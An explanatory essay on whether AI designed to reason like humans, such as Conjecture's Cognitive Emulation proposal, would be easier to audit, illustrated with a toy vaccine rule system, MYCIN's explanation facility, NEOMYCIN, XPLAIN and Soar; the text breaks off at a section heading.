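# Would AI built to reason like a human be easier to audit?

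## What is claimed, and what would make an audit easier?

In an audit of an AI system, someone other than the builder establishes what the system does, why, and within what limits. Regulators, courts, customers and safety researchers all have reasons to want one. An auditor of ordinary software can start from the source code. There is no such starting point for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because their behaviour comes from billions of numbers adjusted during training, and no engineer wrote the steps by which those numbers turn a question into an answer.

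Some researchers propose to avoid this difficulty by building AI that reasons the way people do. People could then follow its steps, notice when one is wrong, and know roughly what it can and can't do. The idea is older than language models. MYCIN, a medical program from the 1970s, advised on infections by applying if-then rules obtained from physicians. Soar and ACT-R are cognitive architectures, fixed sets of memories and processes intended to model the mind. Programmers add the knowledge needed for a particular task. People built and used all three, so there is evidence on the claim as well as argument.

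### Conjecture's proposal

The clearest modern statement of the claim is *Cognitive Emulation* (2023), a short plan for AI that reproduces human reasoning. Conjecture, a London AI safety company founded by Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour, published it that February. The company wants AI that is "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess", so the program would have to find its moves by the kind of thinking a human player uses.

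Conjecture wants to emulate the logic of human reasoning rather than the physical brain, so a reasoning step can run on either a neural network or conventional code. Each step must meet two conditions. Its outputs and effects must match what a human mind would logically do, and it must not "leak", which means that nothing unaccounted for may happen in the background. Conjecture compares this to the programming language Rust, which guards against certain memory errors by default. A programmer who wants to work without that protection has to label the code "unsafe", so a reader can find every place where the guarantee lapses. Conjecture wants the same labelling for every part of an AI system that nobody understands. It calls such parts "Magic", which includes most of modern machine learning and, by the company's own account, a good deal of human intuition. Conjecture allows builders to use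 Magic but asks them to use as little as they can and to keep track of where and why they use it.

Conjecture aims to build a bounded system, meaning one designed to keep its abilities within limits that its builders know in advance. It sets those limits at the human range. One reason is that laws and workplaces assume that the people in them have human abilities, and may stop working when that assumption fails. Another is to avoid surprises like those from GPT-3, an early large language model whose users kept discovering new capabilities long after its release. Conjecture would count the project a success if anyone could take a scheme that involves people, replace those people with cognitive emulations, and see no drastic change in how the scheme behaves. The company does not say that such a system would have good values, and it accepts that a malicious or careless user could still do great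 harm with one.

Leahy, who led Conjecture until 2026 according to Wikipedia's *Connor Leahy*, told the podcast Clearer Thinking in June 2023 what an auditor would receive. A user who asked the finished system for a computer program would also get a causal trace of the thoughts, evidence and logical steps that led to the program. The user could open any step and ask what it was based on. Leahy contrasted this with GPT-4's explanations of its own answers, which can change completely when the user asks again.

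He offered the computer on his desk as proof that such traces are possible. No single person understands all of it, but thousands of people at Apple, its chip maker and its assembler had to explain their parts to one another to build it, so every step is within human understanding. The host, Spencer Greenberg, objected that scientists often reach an idea by intuition and work out the checkable argument afterwards. Leahy largely agreed. He called intuitive reasoning "horrifically complicated", guessed that reproducing it cleanly would take fifty years of research, and suggested using language models for it instead. The trace he promised would therefore include some opaque components, and an auditor could read their inputs and outputs but not what happened in between.

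Conjecture made firmer promises that summer. Its *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (2023) told prospective customers that the systems would show their working in language users could read and edit, and that there would be guarantees about what a system will do and why. The company itself used the word *auditable* for its goal, in a phrase quoted in *What is Conjecture's research agenda?*

### A system of three rules

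MYCIN, Soar and ACT-R all store knowledge as production rules. A production rule is an if-then rule that acts when its conditions match the current contents of working memory, the store of facts and goals that the system is using at the moment. An invented example shows how such rules produce a decision. Suppose a pharmacy uses a small program to accept or reject deliveries of a vaccine that must stay between 2 °C and 8 °C. Each box carries a temperature logger. The program has these rules:

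- Rule 1: IF the delivery is vaccine AND the highest logged temperature is above 8 °C, THEN note that the delivery got too warm.
- Rule 2: IF the delivery got too warm, THEN reject it.
- Rule 3: IF the delivery is vaccine, THEN accept it.

The program works in cycles. In each cycle it compares every rule with working memory, picks the matching rule with the lowest number, and carries out that rule's action. The action usually changes working memory, and so changes which rules match next. The program never uses a rule twice on the same facts, and it stops once it has accepted or rejected the delivery.

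A box arrives whose log peaked at 11 °C. Working memory starts with two facts, "delivery is vaccine" and "highest temperature 11 °C".

| Cycle | Rules that match | Rule that acts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 3 | 1 | Working memory gains "got too warm" |
| 2 | 2 and 3 | 2 | The program rejects the delivery and stops |

Rule 3 matched from the start. If the program had picked the highest-numbered rule instead, it would have accepted the spoiled vaccine at once. So an auditor needs to know both the three rules and how the program chooses among them. Real systems choose in different ways. MYCIN mostly works backward, starting with a conclusion it might draw and searching for rules that would establish it.

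### What an auditor has to do

"Easier to audit" can mean several things, because an audit involves at least five tasks: tracing a decision to its causes, predicting a new decision, finding faults, identifying what the system cannot handle, and re-checking the system after a change. The example of the rejected box shows how much these tasks differ in difficulty, even for a program this small.

The rejection is easy to trace. Rule 2 rejected the box because of the note "got too warm", which rule 1 had added because of the 11 °C reading. Prediction is nearly as easy. If tomorrow's box peaks at exactly 8 °C, the auditor can tell without running the program that it will accept the box, since rule 1 requires a temperature *above* 8 °C.

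Finding faults takes more than reading the rules. If the same box had a log that peaked at 3 °C and fell to −5 °C overnight, the program would accept it, because no rule checks the lowest temperature. Yet freezing ruins many vaccines. Every rule in the program is correct or at least defensible, and only an auditor who knows something about vaccines will notice that one is missing.

To say what the system cannot handle, the auditor has to think about cases the rules have no terms for. If the logger's battery died in transit, working memory holds no temperature, so rule 1 cannot match and rule 3 accepts the box. An accurate statement of limits would be that the program can judge only deliveries with a complete log and gives no warning when the log is missing.

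The manufacturer then certifies certain boxes as safe up to 25 °C, and a programmer adds a fourth rule that accepts any certified box. If the new rule is placed last, it never acts, because rule 2 or rule 3 always reaches a decision first. If it is placed first, it accepts the certified box that peaked at 11 °C, as intended, but it also accepts a certified box that peaked at 40 °C. The rule has the same wording in both places, so an auditor who re-checks only the line that changed will not see either problem.

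Several of these tasks depend on a faithful explanation, one that names what actually caused the decision rather than just a plausible reason for it. "The program rejected the box because its log peaked at 11 °C, above the limit of 8" is faithful. The auditor can test this by changing only the reading to 6 °C, which makes the program accept the box. "The program rejected the box because the courier was late, and late boxes are often spoiled" is not faithful, even if both claims are true, because the program has no rule about arrival time. Leahy makes the same distinction between a causal trace and a narrative story. A wrong decision can still have a faithful explanation, as the program's acceptance of the frozen box does.

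### Three meanings of "human-like"

A system can resemble a person in its behaviour, its procedure or its limits, and can have any one of these resemblances without the others. Conjecture's plan draws on all three. Its test of replacing people with emulations concerns behaviour, the line about chess concerns procedure, and the promise to stay within the human range concerns limits.

Resemblance in behaviour means giving the same answers as a person in the same cases. A neural network that learned from a pharmacist's past decisions might agree with the pharmacist on a thousand boxes by tracking temperature, or by tracking the courier, if one courier's vans happen to run warm. An auditor could not tell which from those answers alone. Real image classifiers, which are programs that label pictures, can likewise agree with people on ordinary pictures while using a different method to tell them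 apart. In a December 2025 talk on AI motives, Joe Carlsmith recalled that someone who wants to fool a classifier can get it to label a gorilla as a school bus, a mistake that no person would make.

A system resembles a person in procedure if it reaches the answer by the same steps: it reads the log, compares it with the limit, and draws a conclusion. Most people mean this kind of resemblance when they say a human-like system would be easy to follow.

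People can hold only a few items in mind at once, and they reason deliberately one step at a time. On Clearer Thinking, Leahy cited the figure of seven items, give or take two, and remarked that people reach for paper when a sum runs past five digits. A system with the same limits would have to work in small steps, each depending on a handful of facts, so an auditor could take in any one step whole. Of the ways an AI could resemble a human, this may help an auditor most. Rule-based programs do not automatically have these limits, because a programmer can write a rule with forty conditions or fill working memory with ten thousand deliveries.

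Leahy also revised his description of the limits on a cognitive emulation. He first said it would be no smarter than a human. Greenberg pointed out that existing programs already beat people at chess and have read more than people have, and Leahy replaced the phrase with "solves problems the way humans solve them". He said such a system might still outperform people because it would not sleep, but it would not invent a technology that the mathematician John von Neumann could not have invented. This limit applies to the kind of reasoning rather than the amount of work, and it is much harder to measure.

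None of these resemblances is the same as having explicit, readable parts. A payroll program in clear code is readable, though no one computes a thousand salaries that way in their head. A doctor's hunch is human reasoning that an auditor can't read. When Leahy and Alfour returned to the subject in *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI* (2024), their best example supported only the case for readability. If a social network's recommendation software were handwritten code, a court could find the line that demoted posts by an ethnic minority, and then find out who wrote it, even if the software didn't think like a person.

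### The argument in four premises

Conjecture does not lay its case out as a formal argument, but the claim that human-like AI would be easier to audit needs all of the following:

1. Human-like reasoning steps are familiar to people.
2. People can check familiar steps more easily than unfamiliar ones.
3. The steps that an auditor reads really do fix the system's behaviour.
4. All of this stays true as the system becomes more capable.

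Conjecture argues that human-like reasoning would be familiar because our species has long experience of the conditions in which human thinking works tolerably well. That experience is mostly of what people do and what happens as a result. A pharmacy manager may know very well that tired pharmacists make errors, but know very little about the steps by which a pharmacist judges a doubtful box. Evidence that people misreport how they reached their own judgements would count against the claim of familiarity. So would a finding that experts do not recognise an accurate record of expert reasoning as anything they do.

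Testing the claim about ease of checking requires a fair comparison, which is rarely available. It would need two equally skilled systems, both written out in full, one following a human procedure and the other following a strange but equally explicit one. If auditors found as many planted faults in the strange system, that would suggest that explicitness makes checking easier and that likeness to human reasoning adds nothing. They might even find more, since a familiar step can look right because it is familiar. Leahy's story about the computer supports a weaker claim than the premise. It shows that people could check every link in principle, though he added that this would be a massive amount of work.

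An investigator can test whether the recorded steps determine the system's behaviour by altering or deleting a step and watching what follows. If the system still reaches the same decision in case after case, the step probably had no effect on it. Opaque components also limit what a trace can explain, though less obviously. Suppose the vaccine program used a neural network for the step "judge whether the packaging looks damaged". The trace would show the network's verdict but not how the network reached it. Conjecture's labels would usefully show the auditor where the trace stops, but they would not explain what happens inside the component. If most of the difficult judgement happens inside labelled components, even a complete and accurate trace may explain very little.

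The premise about growing capability has the least support, and some of the doubts come from Leahy himself. *A response to Conjecture's CoEm proposal*, from April 2023, quotes a Future of Life Institute interview in which he said he expected that one could make a cognitive emulation superhuman just by "changing variables", after which the case for its safety would no longer hold. On Clearer Thinking he called the guarantees quite brittle and said that breaking them would often make the system stronger. Anyone competing on performance would then have a reason to break them. Chess history gives a similar reason for doubt. In a footnote conceding that its approach is slower, Conjecture compares Deep Blue, the IBM program that took a great deal of handcrafting, with AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger. Three readers who published a list of questions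 about the plan in March 2023 wrote that someone who fully understood a two-year-old's brain could say what the child can do now, but not necessarily what the same brain will be able to do at thirty. In practice, a system would count against the premise if tracing and re-checking it took much more work as it grew, or if it began to acquire rules that nobody had written.

If human-like steps turn out to be unfamiliar, or no easier to check, explicit systems may still be easier to audit, though not because they resemble people. It would be more serious if the recorded steps did not determine the system's behaviour, because an auditor could then learn nothing reliable from reading them, however human they looked.

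### The first critics

Most early readers of Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation* wanted to know how the approach would work. One commenter described the post as a list of desiderata for AI safety, not a research agenda, and complained that it was missing a "how". Another asked for a single concrete research path, because problems tend to show up in concrete pathways, and a third asked what the approach would mean in practice. Conjecture had said in the post that it would withhold most technical details because other companies were racing to build AI as powerful as possible. That may be a good reason for secrecy, but it left outsiders without a worked example they could use to test any of the premises.

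Other critics doubted that people are a good model of something easy to understand. *A response to Conjecture's CoEm proposal* observes that proving an individual human safe is no easier than proving a large opaque model safe. It grants that we have a better practical grasp of how people can be dangerous, but this too is knowledge of how people behave, not of how they reason. A commenter who plays chess at about club level made the sharpest version of the objection, writing that most of their sense of a good move came from an intuition that no one could put into words or pass on to another player, and that AlphaZero seemed to play in much the same way. If people do play this way, a program that is good at chess for human reasons would rely mainly on the sort of component that Conjecture wants to minimise.

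Conjecture's post had already answered the objection that brains are opaque, in a footnote about "ems", hypothetical simulations of particular human brains. People who consider ems safe trust that an accurate scan will produce a copy that acts as the original person would, although the copy remains a black box. A cognitive emulation is supposed to be trustworthy because the finished system can itself be understood, so nobody would have to interpret a brain. The case for easier auditing then rests mostly on how the builders put the system together, rather than on its likeness to a human. Conjecture also says that cognitive emulations are understandable enough "by the definition of the paradigm", so a system that proved opaque would not count as one. This definition sets a goal but is not evidence that anyone can reach it.

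*A response to Conjecture's CoEm proposal* adds that security needs could keep outside auditors from examining such a system. Leahy expected it to need tight security, perhaps in partnership with governments, because a thief could remove its limits. Outsiders would then have to take its safety properties at face value, much as they do with opaque models now, even if the system were perfectly legible.

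The three readers with the list of questions also asked which past work had shown how to build powerful systems that people can understand. Conjecture had credited several people and groups with similar ideas, including the interpretability researcher Chris Olah and the research organisation Ought, but had not pointed to a finished system. MYCIN, whose users could ask it to explain its advice, is an early candidate.

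## What could MYCIN explain about its own advice?

A doctor using MYCIN typed in facts about a patient with a serious infection, and the program recommended antibiotics. Edward Shortliffe and Bruce Buchanan designed it at Stanford University. Most diagnostic programs of the time calculated probabilities without following an expert's steps, and doctors found them hard to understand. Shortliffe and Buchanan thought doctors would accept a program's advice only if they could get a reasonable explanation of it. Besides its rules, which numbered about 400 by 1980, MYCIN had an explanation facility that answered questions about the program's reasoning.

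### From a goal to a question

MYCIN's backward search starts from rule 92, which ends in a choice of therapy. The rule first requires the program to gather information about the patient's cultures (samples grown in a laboratory), work out which organisms in them need treatment, and consider circumstantial evidence for other organisms that the therapy should cover. MYCIN treats each requirement as a goal, collects the rules that could settle it, and tries them in turn. The conditions of those rules become goals too. When no rule can settle a goal, the program asks the doctor, and for some facts it asks before trying any rules. Programmers call this method backward chaining.

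As MYCIN runs, it keeps a record that *Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) calls the history tree. Each point in the tree is a goal, with a note of whether MYCIN asked the doctor or tried rules, which rules succeeded, and why the others failed. When a rule's condition raises a new goal, MYCIN places that goal beneath the one it was working on. Because the tree includes failed attempts, an auditor can also find out why the program did not reach a particular conclusion.

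The facility displays a rule by translating it into English. Every rule is built from a library of 60 basic expressions, each with an English template that has blanks for the details. When a programmer edits a rule, the English changes too, so the displayed rule always matches the rule that runs. Explanations of the interpreter, the code that decides which rules to try and when, do not update automatically. Programmers wrote what they knew about the interpreter into separate routines, one for each type of question. Anyone who changed the interpreter would have to update those routines too, or some explanations would become false.

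### Climbing and descending the tree

Whenever MYCIN displayed a question, the doctor could type WHY instead of an answer. MYCIN then showed the goal one level up in the tree and the rule that connected it to the question. Typing WHY again moved up another level. Typing HOW moved down the tree, from a conclusion to the rules or answers that had established it.

Clancey (1983), in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, reproduces a consultation about a patient, J. Smith. MYCIN has already established that Smith has bacterial meningitis, with only circumstantial evidence about which organism caused it. Question 23 is whether Smith is a "compromised host", a patient whose defences against infection are weak. The doctor types WHY three times before answering.

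| Number of WHYs | Goal displayed | Rule displayed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is Smith immunosuppressed? | Rule 343: a patient who is not a compromised host is definitely not immunosuppressed |
| 2 | Has Smith received corticosteroids? | Rule 395: a patient who is not immunosuppressed has definitely not received corticosteroids |
| 3 | Which organisms are causing the infection? | Rule 543: in bacterial meningitis with only circumstantial evidence, corticosteroids point to *E. coli* (0.4), *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (0.2) or *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* (0.1) |

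Corticosteroids are anti-inflammatory drugs that weaken the immune system. The answer to the third WHY finally connects question 23 to the meningitis. MYCIN needed information about the drugs to use rule 543. Rule 395 could supply that information if MYCIN had information about immunosuppression. Rule 343 could supply the information about immunosuppression if MYCIN could establish whether Smith was a compromised host, so it asked.

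The doctor answers no. MYCIN uses rule 343 to conclude that Smith is not immunosuppressed and rule 395 to conclude that Smith has had no corticosteroids. Rule 543 fails on its fourth condition. After the consultation, the doctor asks whether the program considered steroids. The explanation facility cites rule 543 and the condition that was already false. When the doctor asks how MYCIN reached that conclusion, the facility cites rule 395 and question 23.

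This explanation is faithful and useful. The doctor never told MYCIN whether the patient was on steroids. MYCIN concluded with complete certainty that the patient was not, because the doctor answered "no" when asked whether the patient was a compromised host. That inference is safe only if doctors count every patient on steroids as a compromised host. A doctor who had forgotten a recent steroid prescription would have prevented MYCIN from applying a rule about *E. coli* without ever seeing the word "steroids". Readers can see this in the trace but not in the final advice.

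Scott and colleagues give an example of HOW from another consultation. MYCIN has concluded that an organism can grow with or without oxygen, and HOW brings up rule 27, which gave that conclusion a certainty of 0.8 and the alternative, an organism that grows only without oxygen, 0.2. When HOW is used on a laboratory stain, MYCIN displays "You said so" and the number of the question the doctor answered. A doctor who kept using HOW would always end at a rule or at one of their own answers.

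The facility also answered typed questions in a limited form of English. When a doctor asked why MYCIN had ruled out streptococcus, it replied that only rule 33 could have identified the organism as streptococcus, and that the rule requires a round organism, but this one was definitely rod-shaped. It also answered general questions about its rules. When asked when it decides that an organism is a contaminant, it listed ten rules and offered to print any of them. After a change to the system, an auditor could use such a list to find every rule that might need attention, but the list wouldn't show how the change would affect particular patients.

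Many later expert systems copied MYCIN's WHY and HOW commands. *Explaining reasoning*, a review of the field by Southwick (1991), reports an attempt to check the two commands against a list of thirteen kinds of question that an expert might have to answer. They covered at most three kinds, leaving out, for example, questions about which of two options is better.

### What the numbers meant

The number beside each conclusion is a certainty factor, which measures how strongly the rule's author would believe the conclusion if the conditions were definitely true. It runs from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). If the conditions are uncertain, MYCIN multiplies the factor by the certainty of the least certain one. For example, if MYCIN were only 0.5 certain that a patient's meningitis was bacterial, rule 543 would contribute 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 towards *E. coli*.

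When two rules support the same conclusion, the second closes part of the gap that the first left open. Rule 535 treats alcoholism as evidence for *E. coli* with a factor of 0.2. For a patient with bacterial meningitis who is both an alcoholic and on steroids, the two rules together give:

0.4 + 0.2 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.52

The facility displayed the running total of a conclusion's certainty. In one of Scott and colleagues' examples, the certainty that an organism was *E. coli* went from 0.47 to 0.55 to 0.74 as three rules took effect, and the display named each rule. An auditor could check this arithmetic by hand.

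Clancey found that the factors in MYCIN's causal rules generally combined how strongly the evidence pointed to an organism with how important it was to consider that organism when choosing drugs, so 0.4 can't safely be read as a rough probability. Rule 543 helps to decide which organisms the therapy should *cover* before the laboratory has identified any. A physician making that decision considers both how likely an infection is and how much harm it would do if left untreated, but whoever wrote the rule had only one number to express both. A common organism that does little damage and a rare one that kills could therefore have the same factor.

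This limits what an auditor can do with hospital records. Suppose the records showed *E. coli* in only a tenth of the patients who fit rule 543. The factor of 0.4 might be a mistake or deliberate caution about a dangerous infection. The auditor could not tell which from the records, because the rule does not record how much of the number reflects the likelihood of the infection and how much reflects its danger.

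### What no question could reach

Clancey joined the MYCIN project in January 1975, and within months he wrote an essay about its rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to patients under 8. He understood the words but not why the rule was correct. The rule exists because tetracycline binds to the minerals in growing bones and teeth, a process called chelation, and permanently discolours the teeth. MYCIN contains nothing about the chelation or the discolouration.

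A user could not retrieve them by typing WHY. The facility treated WHY as a request for the rule that needed a given fact and the goal that rule served. Randall Davis, who developed this part of the program, had pointed out that MYCIN lacked the knowledge to answer WHY in any other sense.

An auditor needs the missing reason to check the rule and to know when to break it. Clancey gave the age limit as 8 in 1983 and as 7 in his recollections ten years later. An auditor couldn't tell which is right from the rule alone, but could look up when teeth finish forming if they knew the rule was about teeth. If the infection might kill the child and tetracycline would cure it, the drug is worth giving even if it stains the child's teeth. MYCIN could not weigh the infection against the staining, because it had no record that the rule was meant to protect teeth.

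Clancey discovered more gaps when he built GUIDON, a program that used MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. He found that conditions that looked alike served different purposes, though he had expected the knowledge to be in good order already. Rule 535, the alcoholism rule, requires the patient to be over 17. This condition comes just before the one about alcohol and stops the program from asking whether a small child drinks. Clancey calls it a screening clause, and it is not evidence of anything. In another rule, an age between 15 and 55 is evidence for the bacterium *Neisseria meningitidis*. MYCIN's rule language could not mark the difference.

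As a result, GUIDON made a bad mistake that Clancey (1986) calls a pivotal example in *From GUIDON to NEOMYCIN and HERACLES in Twenty Short Lessons*. A student working on the case of a 34-year-old suggested *Neisseria* and gave the patient's age as the reason. GUIDON replied that the age was not evidence for this conclusion. The answer was reasonable, and a rule in the system supported it. But MYCIN had not yet used that rule because some of its other conditions were still unsettled, and GUIDON could not identify age as the condition that mattered medically.

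The order of conditions also followed a plan that no rule stated. "A and B" is logically the same as "B and A", but MYCIN pursued A first, and the people who wrote the rules relied on this. Clancey had to draw diagrams of how the rules called on one another to work out the sequence. MYCIN first settled whether there was an infection, then what kind, then whether any cultures were contaminated, and so on to the particular bacteria. This order moves sensibly from the general to the specific. A doctor could learn that MYCIN was checking for meningitis before checking whether it was bacterial, but not why it went in that order.

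The order in which MYCIN tried the rules for a goal had no medical purpose. It followed the rules' numbers, which reflected the order in which people had entered them. In one consultation, MYCIN asked about neurosurgery, crowded living conditions, alcohol, infections caught in hospital, two throat and ear conditions, removal of the spleen, and burns, in a sequence that *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (Clancey, 1981) calls "completely arbitrary". A doctor watching this might well assume that the program was following up a suspicion, since a colleague who asked such questions probably would be. An auditor who expected human-like reasoning would make the same mistake.

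These gaps made it harder for people who hadn't written the rules to change them safely. Rule 500, for example, is a table that turns the level of protein in a patient's spinal fluid into certainty factors for viral, bacterial, fungal and tubercular meningitis. It has five ranges of protein and up to four factors for each. An expert could explain the idea behind the table by saying that a level below 40 suggests a virus and a level above 100 suggests one of the others, but the system doesn't include that explanation. Clancey thought a physician new to MYCIN would need the program to explain why the table was correct before daring to alter it.

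### Experts who could not give the reason

MYCIN's builders left out some of what the physicians knew, but when Clancey and his colleagues asked physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, the physicians very often couldn't. Others came up with a justification so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not describing steps they consciously took. Clancey's explanation is that the intermediate steps rarely change from one patient to the next, so an expert can go straight from the child's age to the choice of drug.

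Even a justification that is easy to give may not be true. Medical students used to learn that bacteria eat glucose, which helped them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid suggests bacterial meningitis. Research later discredited this explanation for the low glucose, but it remained a useful memory aid.

Clancey reports the physicians' difficulty as the project's general experience, without saying how many he asked or about which rules. Still, it bears directly on the idea that human-like reasoning would be easy to follow. However accurately a program copied these experts, it would go straight from evidence to conclusion as they did, and would not contain the reason. Clancey thought that the central link in MYCIN's rules, such as the one from steroids to certain bacteria, was a psychologically valid association, whereas the screening clauses did not capture how experts think. So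 an auditor could not inspect the grounds for the part of a rule that most resembled human thought. The rules' numbers fully explained their order, even though that order resembled nothing in human thought.

MYCIN's developers had not set out to copy the mind. Scott and colleagues write that an advisory system of this kind "need not be a psychological model". They cared that the program and a human expert used similar knowledge to reach similar answers. Doctors could read MYCIN's reasoning because people had written it as explicit rules, in medical vocabulary, and because the program recorded which rules it used. The program did not search for a diagnosis as a doctor would, and it did not need to for doctors to follow its reasoning.

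### Attempts to record the reasons

The simplest repair was to write a reason beside each rule. In *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge*, Wallis and Shortliffe (1982) described a small prototype that stored medical knowledge as chains of causes, with a written justification for any link they chose not to break down further. They also rated each concept for complexity so that novices and specialists would get different amounts of detail. In their example, overactive parathyroid glands lead to kidney stones through six intermediate steps. A user who claimed little expertise was shown only one of those steps, too much calcium in the blood, and could then ask for more.

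Shorter explanations of this kind are easier to read, but an auditor would need to know that the program had left steps out. The written justifications also may not match what the program does. Swartout (1981), in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, observes that when programmers store an explanation as text beside the code, they can change one without changing the other.

Clancey instead rebuilt MYCIN's knowledge in a new program, NEOMYCIN, which separated the medical facts from the method of diagnosis. The method was a set of meta-rules, or rules about what to consider next. One meta-rule covers a disease's common causes, and a later one has the program pursue any unusual causes. Neither mentions a particular illness, so NEOMYCIN looks up which causes of, say, bacterial meningitis are labelled "unusual". The program also covered diseases that a doctor might confuse with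 meningitis, so it had to compare rival explanations as a physician does. Clancey and Letsinger's paper *NEOMYCIN* calls the program "a psychological model for doing diagnosis", which MYCIN was not.

A user could now ask about strategy. In Southwick's example, when a user asks why NEOMYCIN needs to know whether a patient has recently been in hospital, the program answers that it is trying to round out the diagnostic information by looking into the patient's medical history. Hasling, Clancey and Rennels, in *Strategic Explanations for a Diagnostic Consultation System*, attribute this ability to the fact that the program stores its strategy explicitly and separately from its medical knowledge. NEOMYCIN became more explicit and more human-like at the same time, so we can't tell from it how much being human-like would have achieved without the explicitness. It was made human-like so that students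 could learn its method and use it at the bedside. For an auditor who only wanted to know the program's strategy, a strategy unlike a human's would have worked just as well if it had been written down.

Clancey needed many hours of consultation with the people who wrote the original rules to work out what each condition was for. He warned that the approach could turn an expert into "a taxonomist of his or her own knowledge", a burdensome job that might need a good deal of help. NEOMYCIN still had no record of why its medical rules were true, so a reason like the one about teeth would still be missing. Some of its meta-rules also had an order with no stated reason, the same fault Clancey had found one level down, in MYCIN's rules.

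Swartout tackled the medical reasons. He worked on a program at MIT that advised doctors on digitalis, a heart drug for which the helpful dose is close to the poisonous one. The program produced explanations by translating its code into English. Its explanation for a patient with myxedema, a condition caused by an underactive thyroid, listed four actions. Three only updated the program's internal lists, and the fourth set a "factor of reduction" to 0.67. The explanation contained no plain statement that the program was lowering the dose, and no reason for doing so. Swartout compares such a program to a recipe, which a cook can follow to bake a good cake without knowing what the baking powder is for.

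Swartout's solution, described in *XPLAIN* (1983), was to have a computer write the advisory program and keep its reasons for every step. This required two bodies of knowledge. The domain model holds causal facts. For example, low potassium in the blood makes parts of the heart more likely to start setting their own pace, which can lead to a deadly disturbance of the heartbeat. High calcium and digitalis have the same effect. The domain principles hold methods, including one for preventing poisoning by any drug. Using this method, the system looks for a finding that causes the same dangerous change as more of the drug would, and lowers the dose if the patient has that finding.

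XPLAIN starts with the goal of administering digitalis and breaks it into smaller goals. When it reaches the goal of anticipating poisoning, it compares the principle with the causal facts and finds two matches, low potassium and high calcium. It writes a step for each, then breaks these steps down into basic operations such as multiplication. It also saves the whole tree of goals. When a doctor asks why the program needs the potassium level, XPLAIN uses the tree to explain that low potassium and digitalis both make the heart more likely to lose its rhythm, so the program will lower the dose if potassium is low. Because XPLAIN used the same facts and principle to produce the code, this justification can't stop matching the code, as explanations typed in by hand can.

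The work also exposed a fault in the old program, which had treated myxedema as a condition that makes the heart more sensitive to digitalis. In the new system, the effect of every such condition had to add to the drug's own effect on the heart, and myxedema failed this test. Swartout went back to the medical literature and found that myxedema slows the removal of digitalis through the kidneys, so the drug builds up in the body. The program should have accounted for it in a different part of the calculation. Swartout found the fault as the system's builder, while working out the reasons, and not as an outside auditor reading explanations afterwards. But the old program's step-by-step account of how it handled myxedema had given no sign that the medicine was wrong.

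XPLAIN required much more work from its builders than MYCIN did, because they had to supply the causal facts and general methods behind the program as well as its steps. Swartout rebuilt only major portions of the digitalis program. XPLAIN could not explain to a doctor how it tested for added effects, although the test was a medical matter. The developer also had to supply any numerical weights it needed. XPLAIN could therefore show that it had multiplied a dose of 0.25 by 0.8 because of high calcium, and explain why calcium mattered, but it could not justify the 0.8. Swartout and his colleagues later developed the approach into a framework called Explainable Expert Systems, which also recorded definitions of terms and the trade-offs between alternative methods.

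Auditors often receive a finished program. Swartout considered whether a system could work out the reasons for a program's steps from its existing code. He thought the system would need about as much medical knowledge as XPLAIN and would often find several possible reasons for the same step. Recording the reasons while writing a program is much easier than recovering them later.

Clancey came to doubt that a rule has a single correct justification. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), he recalled that he and his colleagues had thought of justifications as objective documentation of why a rule is correct, and said he now preferred to call them design rationales. He wrote that people can produce any number of arguments for or against a rule, and that the arguments change with the circumstances in which they use it. A useful rationale comes after some experience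 with a system and describes what was wrong with the previous version for the people who worked with it. By this standard, "it stains the teeth" is a good argument for the tetracycline rule but an incomplete rationale, because an auditor can't learn from it what went wrong before someone added the rule or chose the age limit.

Clancey once labelled his printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows". In 1993 he thought a more accurate label would have been "Our representations of what Drs. Shortliffe, Blum, and Yu know". He also no longer believed that a system can be transparent in itself, because transparency depends on how its design fits the practices of the people around it. The trace of J. Smith's consultation, for example, shows exactly how the answer to question 23 ruled out steroids. But to judge whether that was safe, an auditor would have to find out whether the doctors who used MYCIN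 considered a patient on steroids a compromised host.

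## What could people inspect in Soar agents?

John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom created Soar in the 1980s. Unlike MYCIN's developers, they wanted to model the mind, and Newell argued that Soar could serve as a unified theory of cognition, a single account of how people remember, decide and learn. Programmers have since used Soar to control robots, simulated aircraft and characters in computer games. They write each agent's knowledge as rules. Soar gives every agent the same memory systems and the same procedure for running the rules, so an auditor has to learn the procedure only once.

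### How a Soar agent decides

In the vaccine program, one rule acted in each cycle, and the numbering of the rules determined which one. But *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2022) explains that in Soar, all the rules that match working memory act at the same time, and most of them only help the agent decide which operator to choose next. An operator can be an outward action, such as turning left, or an inward one, such as adding two numbers or recalling a fact.

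A decision cycle begins when Soar puts new information from the agent's sensors into working memory. Some rules then add detail to the description of the situation, for example by recording that an object less than eight inches away is close enough to pick up. Other rules propose operators, and still others compare them. These last rules can mark an operator as better than or equal to another, as the best or worst possible, or as unacceptable. When no more rules match, a fixed procedure uses these marks to select an operator. Other rules then carry it out, and Soar sends any resulting commands to the motors.

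One of Laird's examples is an agent that builds a tower of blocks. If three blocks sit on top of others, one rule proposes three operators, one for moving each block to the table. A second rule rejects any operator that would move a block already in the tower. Once the agent has selected an operator, a third rule sends the command. An auditor can therefore find separate rules that show why the agent considered a move, why it preferred that move and how it carried the move out, whereas MYCIN's rules mixed these kinds of information together.

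Soar reaches an impasse when two proposals remain and no rule compares them, when no rule proposes anything, or when no rule can carry out the operator the agent has selected. Soar then opens a substate, a separate workspace where the agent tries to resolve the impasse using the same decision cycle. To choose between two moves, the tower builder might simulate each one and compare the results. A substate can also reach an impasse, so a large task becomes a stack of smaller ones. For instance, moving a block requires picking it up, which requires moving the gripper above it. An auditor can look at the stack to see which larger task each step serves.

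Soar agents can also learn from rewards, by adjusting numbers that estimate how well an operator will turn out. Soar uses these numbers only when the other comparisons leave the choice open, so a programmer can forbid a dangerous action outright and leave the agent to learn the rest. But as with MYCIN's certainty factors, an auditor can see that an operator rated 0.7 was chosen over one rated 0.6 without learning why the ratings differed.

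### A decision and the rule it leaves behind

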